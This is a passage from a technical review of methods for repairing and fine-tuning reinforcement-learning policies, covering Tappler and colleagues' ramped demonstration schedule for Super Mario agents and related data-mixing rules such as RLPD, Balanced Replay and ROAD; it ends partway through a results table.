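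Several variations suggest that the content of the warm-up matters. Filling the buffer with random actions helped little more than leaving it empty, so the benefit does not come just from having more data. The same number of records from the old dataset also worked less well than fresh ones from the trained policy. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made learning unstable, and one of 20,000 steps slowed improvement on a kitchen task.

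Even with the warm-up, performance dipped briefly after the first updates, but it recovered faster than with CQL or Cal-QL. Zhou and colleagues also trained only the value network for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps, but this delayed the dip until the policy began to change. They argue that no method can always avoid a dip once the old data are gone, because in some tasks a tiny change in an action turns success into failure.

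Zhou and colleagues also found that the policy's behaviour changed little in the states it met during the new training but drifted in the states of the old dataset. They regard this drift as harmless because the old maze data covered routes irrelevant to the new goal. But a developer who repairs a deployed policy may need its behaviour in those rarely visited states to stay the same, and success on the current task would not reveal a change there.

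### Later tests of the explanations

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the warm-up in a wider range of settings in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* and found that it does not always keep the value estimates stable. In one example, the trained policy performed worse than its training dataset, the loss on the old data rose above 1,000, and the estimates diverged. In another, where the policy performed better than its dataset, the loss peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. This supports the link between diverging estimates and failed training. It also means the 5,000-step warm-up is unsafe for a policy that has learned its old data badly.

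The direction of the errors may vary even within one training run. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared value estimates with actual returns for robot-arm policies at early, middle and late stages of training. The estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so neither making them more cautious nor setting a lower limit on them would fix every error. The paper also reports informally that earlier warm-start methods did not eliminate the dip.

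Their remedy uses several value networks, each of which estimates how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The policy changes only where all the estimates have the same sign, and the update uses the estimate closest to zero. If three networks give +3, +1 and +5, the update uses +1. If they give +3, −1 and +5, it uses 0. This greatly reduced the dip in their simulated tasks. It also suits policy repair because it leaves behaviour unchanged where the evidence is unclear, although it would not filter out a mistake that all the networks share.

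De Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, offer a different explanation, based on the path training takes through the network's weights. They gave agents 5,000 warm-up steps and drew half of each batch from the old data, yet performance still dropped with several established methods. Larger datasets did not help, even when they held enough information to learn an optimal policy. Blends of the weights from before and after the new training often performed worse than both originals. They conclude that the two good policies were separated by a low-reward valley, which training had to cross.

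The drops mostly occurred in the tasks where such valleys were found, which supports the idea without proving it, since training rarely follows a straight line. In the stability-gap experiments of Pusch and colleagues, the performance of SAC agents dipped even though the blended policies did well, which counts against the idea as a general explanation. The two explanations can both be true, since wrong value estimates could determine the direction of training while the valley determines how much performance is lost by moving in that direction.

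De Lara and Shkurti's remedy works on the value estimates. During the original training, it makes them fall smoothly as actions get further from the recorded ones, instead of lowering them for all untried actions alike. Performance did not drop at the switch in any of six tasks, and in four of them regret was 34% to 58% lower than with the best alternative.

If inherited value estimates cause the damage, a developer could also discard them and keep only the policy. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested this on six robot-arm tasks in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* They trained a policy by imitation, then continued training it with either a pretrained value network or a randomly initialized one. The pretrained network brought little or no lasting benefit, and in several tasks it slowed learning. One reason is that it had learned the values of the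 old policy, which differ from those of the better policy that training is meant to produce. Another is that a single policy takes nearly the same action each time it reaches a given state, so its data give the network little basis for comparing actions.

Dong and colleagues therefore extended the warm-up by letting several policies, all trained on the same kind of data, fill the buffer together. On average, final performance was 26% better than with a pretrained value network.

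Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, likewise discarded the value network. They trained a new one on the old data for 0.5% of all training steps before the agent began to gather experience. Across five groups of simulated manipulation tasks, this matched or beat keeping the old network. The largest improvement was on a puzzle, where the success rate was about 0.7 with the new network and less than 0.4 with the old one. The new network's estimates were also more accurate throughout later training on a small grid where the researchers could calculate the true values, though they had designed the grid so that the old data were misleading.

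Zhou and colleagues found that keeping the old value estimates sped up learning in mazes, where the old data covered many routes, but made little difference in some other tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a second value network on old data and a little new experience, then shifts the policy's guidance from the old network to the new one on a schedule. Adding the second network improved results in almost every environment, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradual shift.

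### What a policy trained by imitation escapes

Pure imitation trains a policy to reproduce the expert's recorded action in each state. This target doesn't depend on the network's current output, so there is no bootstrapping and no value estimate to inflate or depress. The policy therefore cannot abandon a good action because an untried one has an estimate of 14, or because the good action's estimate is stuck at 3. It is still subject to interference, forgetting and the stability gap, and it copies any mistakes in the demonstrations because it has no measure of which actions turn out well. If a developer continues its training with a value network, as Dong and colleagues did, the faults in value estimation described above become possible again.

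The difference matters especially when the new data are demonstrations. Beside the lava, the robot's estimates are 48 for east and 47 for south. The expert always moves south, so the demonstrations don't show what happens when the robot moves east. An imitation learner copies the move south, which fixes its behavior. A value learner can train on the same demonstrations, keep its estimate of 47 for south, and still walk east into the lava, because nothing in the data corrects its estimate of 48 for east. It needs either records of the failed runs or an extra training term that pushes the estimates for other actions below the estimate for the expert's choice.

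## A repair procedure that raises the expert share step by step

Tappler and colleagues repair agents that act on value estimates, so demonstrations alone would not be enough. They take an existing algorithm that adds the kind of training term just described and change how it mixes old and new experience.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm, DQfD, in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. They wanted an agent to perform reasonably from its first action instead of after millions of bad ones. During pre-training, the agent does not act, and its network learns only from demonstrations, for 750,000 updates in their experiments. The agent then begins to act and trains on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own experience. Once the replay buffer is full, new records overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.

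Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

J = J_1 + λ1 J_n + λ2 J_E + λ3 J_L2

J_1 measures how far an estimate is from the bootstrapped target of the previous section. To reduce overestimation, the current network picks the best next action and an older copy of the network supplies its value. J_n does the same but adds up ten recorded rewards before it falls back on an estimate, so the expert's eventual success affects the estimates for much earlier moves. J_L2 penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of demonstrations. J_E is the margin term:

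J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The robot estimates 48 for east and 47 for south, the expert's action, so the margin term is (48 + 0.8) − 47 = 1.8. Training lowers the estimate for east and raises the one for south until the term is zero, which happens when south's estimate is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

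The margin term corrects the order of the estimates but not their size. Estimates of 47.4 for south and 46.6 for east would satisfy it, although the true value of east is −51. The term applies only to demonstrations, because the agent's own moves are not examples to copy.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve plays of each by one person as demonstrations. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the games than a comparable agent without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. When they removed the margin term on two games, the agent started with a much lower score and improved more slowly. They also tested an agent whose buffer started full of demonstrations, which new records gradually replaced. It did worse than DQfD, and they conclude that an agent must keep using expert data after pre-training, though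 this agent also lacked pre-training and the margin term.

In DQfD, the expert share depends on sampling priorities and is not set directly. The learner draws a record more often if its last error was large. It also adds 1 to the priority of each demonstration record and 0.001 to the priority of each of the agent's own records. A demonstration record is drawn about 16 times as often as one of the agent's own if neither has any remaining error, but only about 1.6 times as often if both have an error of 0.5. On most games the expert share settled at a nearly constant level, but on the hardest ones it kept rising as the agent reached new screens.

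In a repair, the expert share should rise gradually, but this rule would probably start it high and then lower it. Errors are largest where the policy fails, so the new demonstrations would dominate the earliest updates and fade as the policy learned from them. Tappler and colleagues keep the four losses but set the share themselves. Demonstrations make up half of every batch when they train a new agent, but the share starts at zero when they repair an old one.

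### Finding the failures and the examples

The repair begins with a search for situations in which the policy fails. The search method comes from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues. A simple program plays the game by trial and error. When Mario dies, the program goes back to the last point where it had a choice and tries a different action, and it continues this way until it reaches the end of the level. If the environment is partly random, the program repeats each action often enough to see the possible outcomes. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, it needs log(0.1) / log(0.9) repetitions, which rounds up to 22.

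The search produces one successful run and also a list of dangerous places. A *boundary state* is a point on the successful run that the program had to return to after every other continuation it tried ended badly. The edge of a pit is a typical example, because a wrong move there is fatal but a right one still exists.

Each boundary state becomes a test. The tester replays the successful run up to that point and then hands control to the policy for a fixed number of moves, too few to reach the next boundary state. If the agent dies, the test fails. In the repair experiments, one move in a hundred is random, so repeated tests also cover states slightly off the recorded path. The third level of Super Mario Bros. yielded 31 tests, and the fourth yielded 16.

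The search program produces the demonstrations by playing 5,000 variations of the same successful run, favouring those that earn a high return and visit new states. To check their quality, one of the researchers recorded 50 successful runs of each level by hand. New agents trained on the program's runs did about as well as those trained on the human runs, although the human runs led to faster learning on Level 3. The expert in a repair can therefore be a program, as long as the task runs in a simulator that can restart thousands of times, a condition few physical robots meet.

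The repair procedure keeps only the demonstration records within a distance D of a state where a test failed. In Mario, distance is the difference in horizontal position, and D is the number of moves in a test multiplied by the average distance Mario covers per move. If a test lasts 40 moves and Mario advances 3 units per move, the repair set includes every demonstration record from 120 units before the failure to 120 units after it. This range includes the approach to the failure, where the mistake may lie. The measure is crude, however, because a record of Mario on a high platform counts as close to a failure on the ground below.

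### The schedule in numbers

Ordinary DQfD would now pre-train on the repair set alone, with an expert share of 1. Tappler and colleagues instead first let the unrepaired policy play until its buffer holds 20,000 records of its own experience, much as Warm-Start RL does. These records include the sound behaviour that the repair should preserve, as well as some of the policy's failures, which provide the evidence about wrong moves that demonstrations lack.

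Then come 200,000 updates, during which the agent does not act and the expert share rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/2. A batch of 32 can only contain whole records, and the procedure rounds the expert part up. In update number *i*, the number of expert records is

⌈32 × ½ × i / 200,000⌉ = ⌈i / 12,500⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The straight line turns into a staircase with 16 stairs, each 12,500 updates long and one expert record higher than the last. The table shows five of them.

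| Updates | Expert records in the batch | Own records in the batch | Expert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12,500 | 1 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 12,501–25,000 | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |
| 37,501–50,000 | 4 | 28 | 12.5% |
| 87,501–100,000 | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| 187,501–200,000 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Over the whole ramp, the learner draws 1.7 million expert records and 4.7 million of its own. The average expert share is 26.6%, so a constant share of 8 or 9 records per batch would use almost the same amount of expert data. The learner draws each of its own 20,000 records about 235 times. In the experiment that Schaul and colleagues describe, extensive training like this on a fixed set of a policy's own experience sometimes made a good policy collapse.

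The first step raises the expert share from zero to 3.1%, because a batch of 32 must contain at least one expert record to include any. In the two-weight example, that share is enough to complete about three quarters of the repair. If a real network behaved similarly, the first step would make most of the change and the other fifteen would add little. Larger batches would allow a smaller first step. With 256 records, the ramp would have 128 steps and start at a share of 0.4%.

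As in the earlier gradient calculation, a few expert records can determine most of an update even when their share is low. A low share should make that update smaller, but the Adam optimiser, which Tappler and colleagues use, may cancel part of the reduction because it adjusts each weight's step for the recent size of its gradients.

After the ramp, the agent starts to play again. For 5,000 episodes, each a complete attempt at the level, half of every batch comes from the repair set and half from the agent's own buffer, where new records now replace the oldest. If an episode lasts 200 moves, the buffer's contents are completely replaced within 100 episodes. The remaining 4,900 episodes use no records from the unrepaired policy, so the old behaviour survives only if the repaired policy keeps producing it.

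The tests then run again. If the new policy fails any, a second round begins with a fresh buffer of the new policy's experience. The second round's repair set covers the failures from both rounds, so that the second repair does not undo the first.

### Two levels of Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tested the repair on agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for 15,000 episodes, and they report results for Levels 3 and 4. For each level, they repaired one trained agent five times and gave five copies of it another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training. Two rounds of repair take 10,000 episodes and the search for demonstrations takes another 5,000, so both approaches use the same number of episodes. However, the repaired agents also get hundreds of thousands of extra network updates during the ramps.

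As further precautions, the first round of the repair gave the margin term a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, to change the policy carefully, and reduced the rate of random moves ten times as fast as in ordinary training, because the policy already played fairly well.

On Level 3, a short level full of pits, the original agent had never found a good policy, and further ordinary training made it neither better nor safer. After the first round of repair, it passed nearly all the safety tests but still earned little reward because it was dying at a point in the level that no test covered. The researchers used the length of the failed runs to locate this point and added demonstrations from around it. Because this required a larger change to the policy, they also raised the weight of the margin term back to 1 and lengthened the ramp to 500,000 updates, or 31,250 per stair. After the second round, the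 agent earned more reward than agents trained with demonstrations from the start, and it still seldom failed the safety tests.

Three things changed between those rounds, so the improvement could have come from the additional demonstrations, the stronger margin term or the slower ramp. The demonstrations seem the most likely cause, since the agent had been dying in a place where the repair set had no examples. Level 3 is also an odd test of a repair, because the original policy played badly there and the new data had little good behaviour to damage.

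Level 4 is closer to the usual situation, because the original agent already earned a high reward and the repair only had to make it safer. Continuing the ordinary training made it less safe. The reward function helps explain how an agent can score well while playing unsafely. A death subtracts only as much reward as 25 units of forward movement earn, plus whatever the agent would have earned in the rest of the level, so a death near the end reduces the total reward only slightly.

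The first round of repair on Level 4 also reduced safety, through the regressions described at the start, and made the reward unstable. After the second round, only one of the 16 tests still failed, and only in three of the five runs.

This first round is the most informative result about the ramp because it failed with every safeguard in place. The expert share rose in sixteen steps, most of the data came from the policy's own play, and the margin term was weak, yet the policy still lost behaviour that had been sound. The second round used the same kind of ramp and succeeded. The repair set had certainly changed, as it now included the situations where the first round had damaged the policy's behaviour. The coverage of the demonstrations probably mattered more here than how quickly they entered the batches.

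### The lava grid

The other repair experiment used a grid of three rooms with doors and lava, in which the agent sees an image of the grid and has to reach the goal. Tappler and colleagues report that the original policy failed 16% of 5,000 tests, compared with an average failure rate of 0.62% after repair. Further ordinary training did not reduce the failures, and its results varied widely from one set of tests to the next. Repaired agents also reached the goal in fewer steps.

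The reported failure rate of 0.16 before repair is doubtful, because the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, with a true figure of 0.016. A standard deviation of 0.013 after extended training is also described as exceptionally high, which makes sense for failure rates of one or two per cent but hardly for 16%. The repair cut failures in 5,000 tests from 800 to 31, a factor of 26, if the original rate was 0.16, but from 80 to 31, a factor of 2.6, if it was 0.016. The repair helped in either case, but it is safer to assume the smaller effect.

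It is also unclear how good the original policy was. The same paper lists this grid among those that ordinary training could not learn, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that reaches the goal by a longer route.

### Whether the ramp contributed

The ramp is meant to prevent the distribution of training data from shifting drastically compared with the original training. It does this for the batches, but the experiments cannot show whether it leads to a better policy, because every repair used the ramp. No run started with an expert share of one half or kept the share constant at a lower level.

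Access to demonstrations could account for the whole difference between repair and extended training, because only the repaired agents in that comparison had them. On Level 3, ordinary agents hardly progressed, while new agents trained with demonstrations learned the level.

Several other safeguards accompanied the ramp. The agent's own experience made up about three quarters of the data during the ramp, whereas ordinary DQfD pre-trains on none. In the Mario repairs, the weaker margin term reduced the effect of each demonstration, and the faster decay of random moves kept the agent closer to its existing behavior. Separate experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a buffer of the policy's own fresh experience protects it. The best evidence for the ramp itself still comes from Patil and colleagues, whose gradual schedule reduced temporary drops but hardly changed final accuracy.

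That pattern makes this use of a ramp harder to justify. Tappler and colleagues retrain their agents in a simulator, where a temporary drop in performance harms nobody, so the ramp is worthwhile only if it produces a better final policy. It might do so indirectly, because the pre-trained policy collects the experience for the next 5,000 episodes, and a policy that had forgotten how to get past the first pit would collect nothing from the rest of the level. An image classifier could not show this effect, because its training data do not depend on how well it performs. However, the demonstrations and the agent's remaining records of its own play might restore the lost behaviour before the new episodes begin.

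A modest experiment could settle this. Starting from the same trained agent, one run would use the ramp, another a constant 16 expert records per batch, and a third a constant 8 or 9, each for the 200,000 updates. Researchers would run the safety tests and measure the return immediately after the updates and again after the 5,000 episodes. Comparing the ramp with the constant 16 would show whether a sudden start does harm, and comparing it with the constant 8 or 9 would separate the effect of the gradual rise from that of using less expert data.

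The first half of this experiment would be quick. When Tappler and colleagues trained new Mario agents, 200,000 updates took about 26 minutes on one graphics card. The 5,000 episodes take far longer. *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), which describes the published code and data, reports that a single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and three days. Five runs of each version would also be too few to detect a small difference; Pusch and colleagues used 50 in the stability-gap experiments.

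### Later repairs without the ramp

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of searching for crashes and wanted to know whether the crashes they found were useful for repair. They judged the procedure of Tappler and colleagues too complex and too closely tied to its scenarios to carry over to their own. Instead, they used a buffer with 90,000 ordinary records from the agent's original training and 10,000 from runs that ended in a crash. Each crash record was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one.

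These weights give new data a 53% share (100,000 / 190,000) from the first update, slightly above the highest share in Tappler and colleagues' stepwise schedule. Kang and colleagues protected the old behaviour mainly by keeping updates small, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of that in the Mario experiments, and by making only 50,000 of them.

Their agent was a simulated two-legged robot that fell over on 1.6% of 1,000 randomly generated terrains. After each repair, they repeated the search for crashes and reran the robot on the same 1,000 terrains. The table shows the results for four of the search methods that supplied crash records. The last column gives the share of terrains on which the failure was a regression.

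| Source of the crash records | Fewer crashes found by the same search | Failure rate on the 1,000 terrains | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 19.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 11.8% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| QDFuzz | 41.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Random search | 8.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

After each of the four repairs, most failures were regressions, meaning failures on terrains the robot had handled before the repair. With the SeqDivFuzz records, the failure rate stayed at 1.6%, but about 14 of the 16 failures were regressions, so the repair must have fixed about as many failures as it introduced. The QDFuzz repair looked best when Kang and colleagues searched for crashes with the same method that had supplied its training records, but the robot fell more often on the random terrains than before.

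After a policy was repaired using crashes found by a method called CureFuzz, random search also found 48% more crashes in it than in the original policy. Kang and colleagues suspect that highly unusual crashes shifted the training distribution too far. They advise developers to choose representative crashes and check for regressions throughout a repair.

This experiment differs in too many ways to supply the missing comparison, although it introduced new data abruptly, at a share of about one half, and produced many regressions. The new data were crash records, which show the actions that end badly but not what the robot should have done instead. The repair used neither demonstrations nor a margin term, and the robot, learning algorithm and step size were also different. Tappler and colleagues also saw regressions after their first round on Level 4, but they did not report them as a rate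 comparable with these.

Other work tries to protect old behaviour in different ways. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) start some training runs from states where tests found a fault. They do this less often when rewards fluctuate, because too much of this training can make a policy lose its ability to do the ordinary task. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* repairs the policy together with a network that estimates safety, and treats safety as a constraint on the training. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a method that repaired 117 of 244 unsafe driving scenarios and kept 99.1% of the safe ones safe, whereas reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios severely damaged the original policy's abilities.

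## Choosing how much new data each update uses

Tappler and colleagues raised the expert share to one half but did not compare that level with others. Researchers have studied the choice more closely in offline-to-online reinforcement learning, where they have tried fixed shares, schedules, rules that favour certain old records, and rules that adjust the share during training.

In these studies, the new data are the policy's own recent experience, and the old data come from other policies or from people. A new-data share of 90% means that 90% of each batch comes from the policy's recent play. In a repair, the new data come from experts and the old data come from the policy itself, which limits how far these results apply.

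### Half and half

The simplest method puts old and new records in one replay buffer and samples each with equal probability, as Warm-Start RL does with its warm-up records. Benchmark datasets often hold a million old records, so new records make up only 1% of the buffer after 10,000 new steps and 20% after 250,000. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, tested this method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Performance was steady at first but improved slowly. When they used only new records, the average return dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000.

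In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) fix the share of new data in each update at one half. Their method, RLPD, keeps old and new records in separate buffers. After each action, it stores the new record, draws half a batch from each buffer, and updates the value estimates and the policy on the combined batch. It can repeat the draw and the update several times before the next action. The networks start with random weights, with no pretraining on the old data.

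Equal halves were not enough to keep training stable. On complex tasks the value estimates grew without limit, for the reasons that make untried actions look too good. Ball and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network to a fixed size. The estimate then has a ceiling for every action, including actions that appear nowhere in the data:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

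Here ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights in the network's last layer. They also trained ten value networks at once, so that an error in one would have less influence.

RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each of three groups of simulated tasks, which totalled 21 tasks with ten random seeds each. In one test, the old data was only 22 human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks. RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but it made no progress on any of these tasks without layer normalisation.

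Ball and colleagues also compared an even split of old and new data with a single buffer that started full of old data. When the old data were plentiful but mediocre, the single buffer helped at first but later limited the agent's improvement, probably because too few records came from the current policy. They tested other fixed shares of new data and found that the exact share mattered little. Using 75% new data gave slightly better final performance on one walking task, but it made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with rare rewards. They recommend 50% as a compromise.

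*SERL* (2024), a software package that builds on RLPD, has since brought the rule to physical robots and can use demonstrations as the old data. Half of each batch then comes from an expert and half from the robot's own experience, as in the last stage of Tappler and colleagues' repair. The success of RLPD shows that an agent can learn well from such batches, but it provides no evidence about regressions, because a network that starts with random weights has no sound behaviour to lose.

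### Raising the share as new data arrive

Robotics researchers had gradually increased the share of new data in training well before the repair experiments. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick up unfamiliar objects from a bin. They first trained a value network on 580,000 recorded grasp attempts for 5 to 15 million updates. Seven robots then collected new attempts while training continued, and the share of new data rose from 1% to 50% over the first million updates of this phase.

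Kalashnikov and colleagues used the ramp to avoid overfitting, which happens when a network memorises a small set of examples instead of learning general patterns from them. The robots produced new records slowly, so there were very few at first. Suppose the robots add one record for every eight updates, which is within the range the researchers report, and the share of new data rises in a straight line. After 10,000 updates, they have added 1,250 records. With a fixed share of one half, a batch of 32 would include 16 new records, so the learner would reuse each one about every 78 updates. With the ramp, the share at that point is only 1.5%, and the learner reuses each one about every 2,600 updates. By the end of the ramp, the robots have added 125,000 records, and the learner reuses each one about every 7,800 updates.

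The ramp keeps the learner from relying heavily on the first few records. But the ramp works only if new data keep arriving, and a hardware fault could stop the robots for hours. Kalashnikov and colleagues therefore tied the number of updates to the number of new records, so training could not run far ahead of data collection.

After 28,000 new grasps, the success rate on unfamiliar objects was 96%, compared with 87% for training on recorded data alone. This shows that the new data helped, but not whether increasing its share gradually did, because there was no comparison with a fixed share.

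Another of their experiments suggests that mixing sources can also help when there is no earlier ability to protect. In simulation, they collected data with a scripted policy and a partly trained one, each with a success rate of about 30%. A new policy trained on 300,000 records from the scripted policy reached 20% success, and one trained on 300,000 records from the partly trained policy reached 37%. With 150,000 records from each, success was 86%. The scripted policy tried too narrow a range of actions, while the partly trained policy's actions were more varied but less purposeful.

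Lee, Seo and colleagues, in *Addressing Distribution Shift in Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Datasets*, a workshop paper from 2020, used a ramp to limit the drop in performance at the switch. At step t the new-data share is

a = a0 + (1 − a0) × min(t, T) / T

where a0 is the starting share and T is the length of the ramp, 125,000 steps in their experiments. With a0 = 0.5, the share is 75% halfway through, and by the end the old data are no longer in use. On simulated walking and running tasks, agents trained with this schedule learned more steadily than agents that used only new data or sampled evenly from one buffer. But a0 was always 0.5 or 0.75, and there was no comparison with a fixed share of one half. The benefit could come entirely from avoiding the two extremes.

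### Favouring old records that resemble current behaviour

A year later, the same team replaced the schedule with Balanced Replay, which gives every old record its own chance of entering a batch. The idea is that some old records are still relevant to what the policy now does, while others describe situations it no longer reaches. Relevance depends on the *density ratio*:

w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a)

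The ratio w is how often a state and action occur in the new data, divided by how often they occur in the old data. If a move occurs four times as often in the new data as in the old, w is 4 for every record of that move.

In tasks with continuous movements, the same state and action almost never occur twice, so counting them is impossible. Lee and colleagues train a small network to estimate the ratio instead. Mathematically, its training is equivalent to teaching a classifier to guess which of the two buffers a record came from, given equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a record a probability p of being new, then

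w = p / (1 − p)

A record that looks 80% likely to be new has a ratio of 4, and one that looks 10% likely has a ratio of 0.11.

The estimated ratios can be extreme, so the method reduces their spread. In the walking and running tasks, it takes the fifth root of each ratio and divides by the average over the old data. A record with a ratio of 32 is then only twice as likely to enter a batch as one with a ratio of 1.

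New records start with a much higher priority so that the learner uses them. If there are a million old records at priority 1, each of the first thousand new records might get a priority of 1,000. The old and new records then have equal total priority, so the new-data share is one half. Once the learner has used a record, its priority changes to the estimated value. The overall share then depends on how relevant the old records appear to be, and nobody sets it directly.

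Old data from random movements soon disappeared from the batches, while old data that included expert play stayed in use throughout training. In three robot-arm tasks, half of the old data were random movements, which the method gradually filtered out.

In most of these tests, Balanced Replay learned faster and more steadily than using only new data or sampling evenly from one buffer. Neither these tests nor the workshop paper compared it with a fixed share of one half. Balanced Replay did not always remove the early drop in performance. On the robot-arm tasks, the agents needed about 200 attempts to regain their initial score, even though Lee and colleagues combined Balanced Replay with several cautiously trained value networks.

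*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that RLPD, by drawing records at random, wastes updates on those that no longer help the policy. As well as whether a record resembles current behaviour, its method considers whether the value network rates the recorded action as better than the policy's average.

### Adjusting the share during training

*ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single share of new data suits every task, dataset and stage of training. Its method treats the choice of share as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards are uncertain. The method picks a share of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, trains with it for a fixed period such as one episode, records a score, and then picks again.

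The score comes from the value network:

score = (Q of the policy's actions − Q of the recorded actions, in old states) − (the same difference in new states)

The first difference estimates how much better the policy has become than the behaviour in the old data. The second helps detect inflated estimates. New records come from recent versions of the policy, so if the current version appears far better than those versions, the value network is probably too optimistic. Suppose the estimates in old states average 12 for the policy's actions and 9 for the recorded actions, and those in new states average 14 and 12. The score is then (12 − 9) − (14 − 12) = 1.

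To choose the next share, the method adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried and picks the highest total:

average score + √(2 ln k / N)

Here k is the number of periods so far, up to 1,000, and N is how many of those used the share in question. After 100 periods, a share used 40 times has a bonus of 0.48 and one used 4 times has a bonus of 1.52. If their average scores are 1.0 and 0.3, the method picks the share used 4 times, because its average score plus bonus is 1.82, compared with 1.48 for the other. In most tasks, only the latest 1,000 periods count, so the choice can change as the policy improves.

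Yang and colleagues compared this method with other rules on 24 simulated tasks: six mazes, 15 walking and running tasks, and three kitchen tasks. All agents had first trained on the old data with implicit Q-learning. The table shows average scores over four random seeds per task.

| Rule | New-data share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No old data | 100% | 54.1 |
| Fixed | 90% | 62.2 |
| Fixed | 80% | 57.3 |
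| Fixed | 70% | 58.7 |
| Fixed | 60% | 56.5 |
| Fixed | 50% | 56.3 |
| Random choice for each period | 50% to 90% | 58.5 |
| Steady rise | from 50% to 90% | 59.0 |
| Balanced Replay | set by the density ratios | 61.8 |
| ROAD | 50% to 90%, chosen by score | 72.0 |

The differences between fixed shares are less reliable than they look, because results varied widely between seeds. In one small maze, the scores for shares of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% were 69.7, 7.8, 38.5, 46.5 and 16.1. At 70%, the spread between seeds was ±33.2, almost as large as the score. The overall average for the 90% share is 4.9 points higher than for the 80% share, but that maze and one walking task account for 4.6 of those points. These results are not enough to conclude that 90% is a better choice than 80%.

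The benefit of keeping some old data is much clearer, at least in the kitchen tasks. The agents scored 4.2, 0.4 and 10.0 on them with only new data, and 38.2, 44.3 and 51.7 when a tenth of each batch was old data. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a kitchen task when they discarded the old data without a warm-up.

Three of the rules in the table use the same average share of new data, 70%, and differ only in when they use more or less of it. The fixed share scored 58.7, the random choice 58.5 and the steady rise 59.0. Timing therefore made no visible difference to the score, much as Patil and colleagues found with image classifiers. But the rise started from a share of 50%, so it does not test a ramp from zero. These averages also don't show whether performance dipped less along the way.

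ROAD's lead of about ten points over the best fixed share is too large to be due to chance differences between seeds. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, each average has a standard error of about one point. ROAD also beat the 66.4 average that a developer would get by knowing the best fixed share for each task in advance. About 85% of its lead over that average came from eight tasks, including all five Hopper tasks. On half of the 24 tasks, ROAD was ahead by less than two points. Switching randomly between the same five shares gained nothing, so using the score to choose between them must have helped.

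Both parts of the score appear to matter. Removing the warning term lowered the result on one Hopper task from 99.1 to 52.8. But the method has not yet had an independent test on these tasks. *Adaptive Offline Data Replay in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and Li, 2025), which shares two authors with the later paper, included the same table of results a year earlier. Liu, Yu and Li warn that poor or misleading old data could harm the method. Yang and colleagues add that the score may become unreliable when the old data are very sparse or narrow.

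### When old data help and when they get in the way

Studies differ on whether keeping the old data helps. For example, Warm-Start RL clearly beat RLPD in a large maze, but RLPD clearly beat Warm-Start RL when a robot hand had to move a ball. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, suggests an explanation, which is that training should stay close to either the pretrained policy or the old dataset, whichever is better. They compare the policy's average return with that of the runs in the dataset.

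They describe the outcome of training with an equation:

best performance = baseline + stability + plasticity

The baseline is the return of the policy or of the dataset, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest performance during training minus the baseline, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the difference between the highest and lowest performance. If the policy starts at 80, the dataset averages 65, and performance falls to 60 before it climbs to 95, the equation gives 80 − 20 + 35 = 95. The equation is true by definition and can't be used alone to make predictions. It is useful because two methods with the same final score can differ greatly in how far performance fell during training.

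To test their explanation, Li and colleagues combined 21 task-dataset pairs with three ways of pretraining, for 63 settings, and ran each with ten seeds. The methods that rely on the policy used no old data and either began with a warm-up of 5,000 steps or kept the cautious penalty from the original training. The methods that rely on the dataset used equal amounts of old and new data, starting from either the pretrained networks or random weights. The table shows how often the better method of each kind won.

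| Before the new training | Settings | Relying on the policy was better | No clear difference | Relying on the dataset was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than dataset | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
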